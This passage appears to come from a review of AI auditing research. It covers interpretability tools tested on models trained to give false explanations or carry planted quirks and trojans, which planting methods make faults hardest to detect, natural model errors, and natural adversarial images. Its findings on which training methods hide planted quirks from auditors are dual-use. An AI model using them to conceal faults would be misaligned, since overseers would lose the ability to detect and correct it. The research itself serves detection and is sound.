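A tool can seem useful in a contest when it only prompts the auditor to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated this effect from the tool's own contribution by varying how models were trained to explain their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based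 on other facts, and a third were not trained to explain it.

The automated auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions, and in some conditions the model's explanation or the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's decisions on new cases. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here A is the best accuracy possible with the information in brackets, D is the set of ten example decisions, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, and Y is the decision on a new case X. The term I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision once the auditor has everything else. If the examples and the explanation already determine the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve accuracy. For a tool to raise the best possible accuracy by five percentage points, I must be at least 2 × 0.05²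 = 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of the information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely.

When a model's explanation was correct, reading it worked at least as well as any tool that used the model's internals. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five points. A gradient measures how much the model's decision would change if an input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, did not reliably help.

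Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients tracked the facts that influenced the decision, while the other readouts mostly reflected which facts were present and their values. A model reading a description of a car has to encode the car's colour, even if its rule doesn't use colour. The failed tools may therefore have described the models' activations accurately without answering the auditor's question.

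### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these contests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. Casper and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because trojans tend to create unusually strong links between a trigger and an answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that faults trained in directly may instead be harder to detect than those that arise by accident.

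*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides strong evidence that some planted faults are too easy to find. Its method compares a model before and after training on a narrow subject. Both versions read 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and the researchers average the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

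δ often revealed the subject of the training, even though the passages had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating δ into words gave "culinary". An automated auditor with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as auditors that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace.

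This method needs a copy of the model from before it had the fault, which auditors often don't have. For a model like GPT-4o, an earlier version may exist, but it would differ in many other ways too.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a fault affects how easy it is to find. They gave small models one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk expressed it about equally often. How easy the quirk was to find still varied greatly between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk.

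More realistic planting often hid the quirk better. In one method, the researchers rebuilt a stage of a model's original training with the quirk included. Quirks planted this way were usually the hardest for activation oracles to find, or close to it. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the answers of the faulty ones. Activation oracles led to the right diagnosis for 16% of these imitators, compared with 41% of the models that had learned the quirk directly. Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably hide the quirk better. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find twice, made it easier to find twice, and made little difference four times. The earlier finding about mixing may therefore not apply to other tools or quirks.

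Planting a fault can also make it harder to find, by damaging the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality recovered, the better the logit lens tended to become at revealing its rule. The logit lens also tended to work better on models with more general knowledge among 19 models with Szablewski and colleagues' quirks (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and the training method could separately affect the models' abilities and the logit lens's performance, but they count against the assumption that tests on artificial faults always overstate how well the tools work.

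### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about natural faults. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a second model look for unexpected behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misread a line of code that picks a random number. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the second model changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

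The researchers then used these experiments as a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. The predictor either had only the transcript or could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

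None of the three tools helped the predictor on either of the two main models tested. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. The weak auditor in AuditBench therefore does not fully explain why such tools fail to help.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why the results differ from those for planted faults. A model trained to hide a secret word may have that word active where nothing in the conversation calls for it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the code example, the cause was the word "max", which was already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The outputs of natural language autoencoders explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that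 changed the behaviour.

The contrast does not isolate the effect of planting, because the tasks differ too. In AuditBench, an auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues describe the behaviour and ask what would change it. The auditor also starts with a transcript that often contains the cause. To separate the two effects, researchers could plant a behaviour whose cause in the prompt is known and use the same prediction task.

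The researchers also excluded tools that change activations, because using them would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations to find causes, but not against interventions such as steering. When an auditor can edit the prompt, a complete investigation costs only about one or two dollars, so there is little need for a prediction. The tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as for finding out whether a model suspected a test without saying so, but they are hard to score in those cases.

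Supporters often recommend these tools for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain odd behaviour, such as a model answering an English question in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder may still have saved the original investigators time, but these cases do not show that they needed it.

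### Photographs picked because a classifier fails on them

Red-teaming can also start from natural errors. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that image classifiers got wrong, covering 200 ImageNet categories that are hard to confuse. Most came from websites where users label or tag their own pictures. The researchers removed a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of confusion to 15 examples and chose clear pictures by hand.

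| Stage | Dragonfly photographs remaining |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 |
| After removing those the networks handled | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| After choosing by hand | 80 |

DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the ResNet-50s used to select the pictures, classified only about 2% of the collection correctly, so the failures were not limited to ResNet-50s. Ordinary classifiers scored at least 90% on normal pictures of the same categories. The researchers estimated that people would score about 90% on the difficult pictures, so most of them were recognizable. The networks tested are several years old.

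Like the error rates on OpenAI's hard prompts, the 2% does not show how often a network fails in ordinary use. The 11% of dragonfly photographs left after the first step is not an error rate either. The filter discarded a picture if the network got a single crop right, so it removed some pictures that a network would normally get wrong. It also kept any picture whose user label was wrong and had been correctly rejected by the network, until someone checked it by hand.

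Limiting repeated confusions also distorts how common each error appears. If a network mistook 1,000 dragonflies for one thing and 10 for another, the shortlist would contain 15 examples of the first error and 10 of the second, reducing a ratio of 100 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. The limit makes it easier to discover different kinds of failure but harder to decide which to repair first.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of the filtered pictures and noticed that networks seemed to associate leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. These are reasonable hypotheses about shortcuts, but the researchers formed them by looking only at failures. As with the stop signs in snow, an auditor would have to check how common leafy branches are among the photographs the filter removed, then edit the branches out of some failures and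 see whether the label changed.
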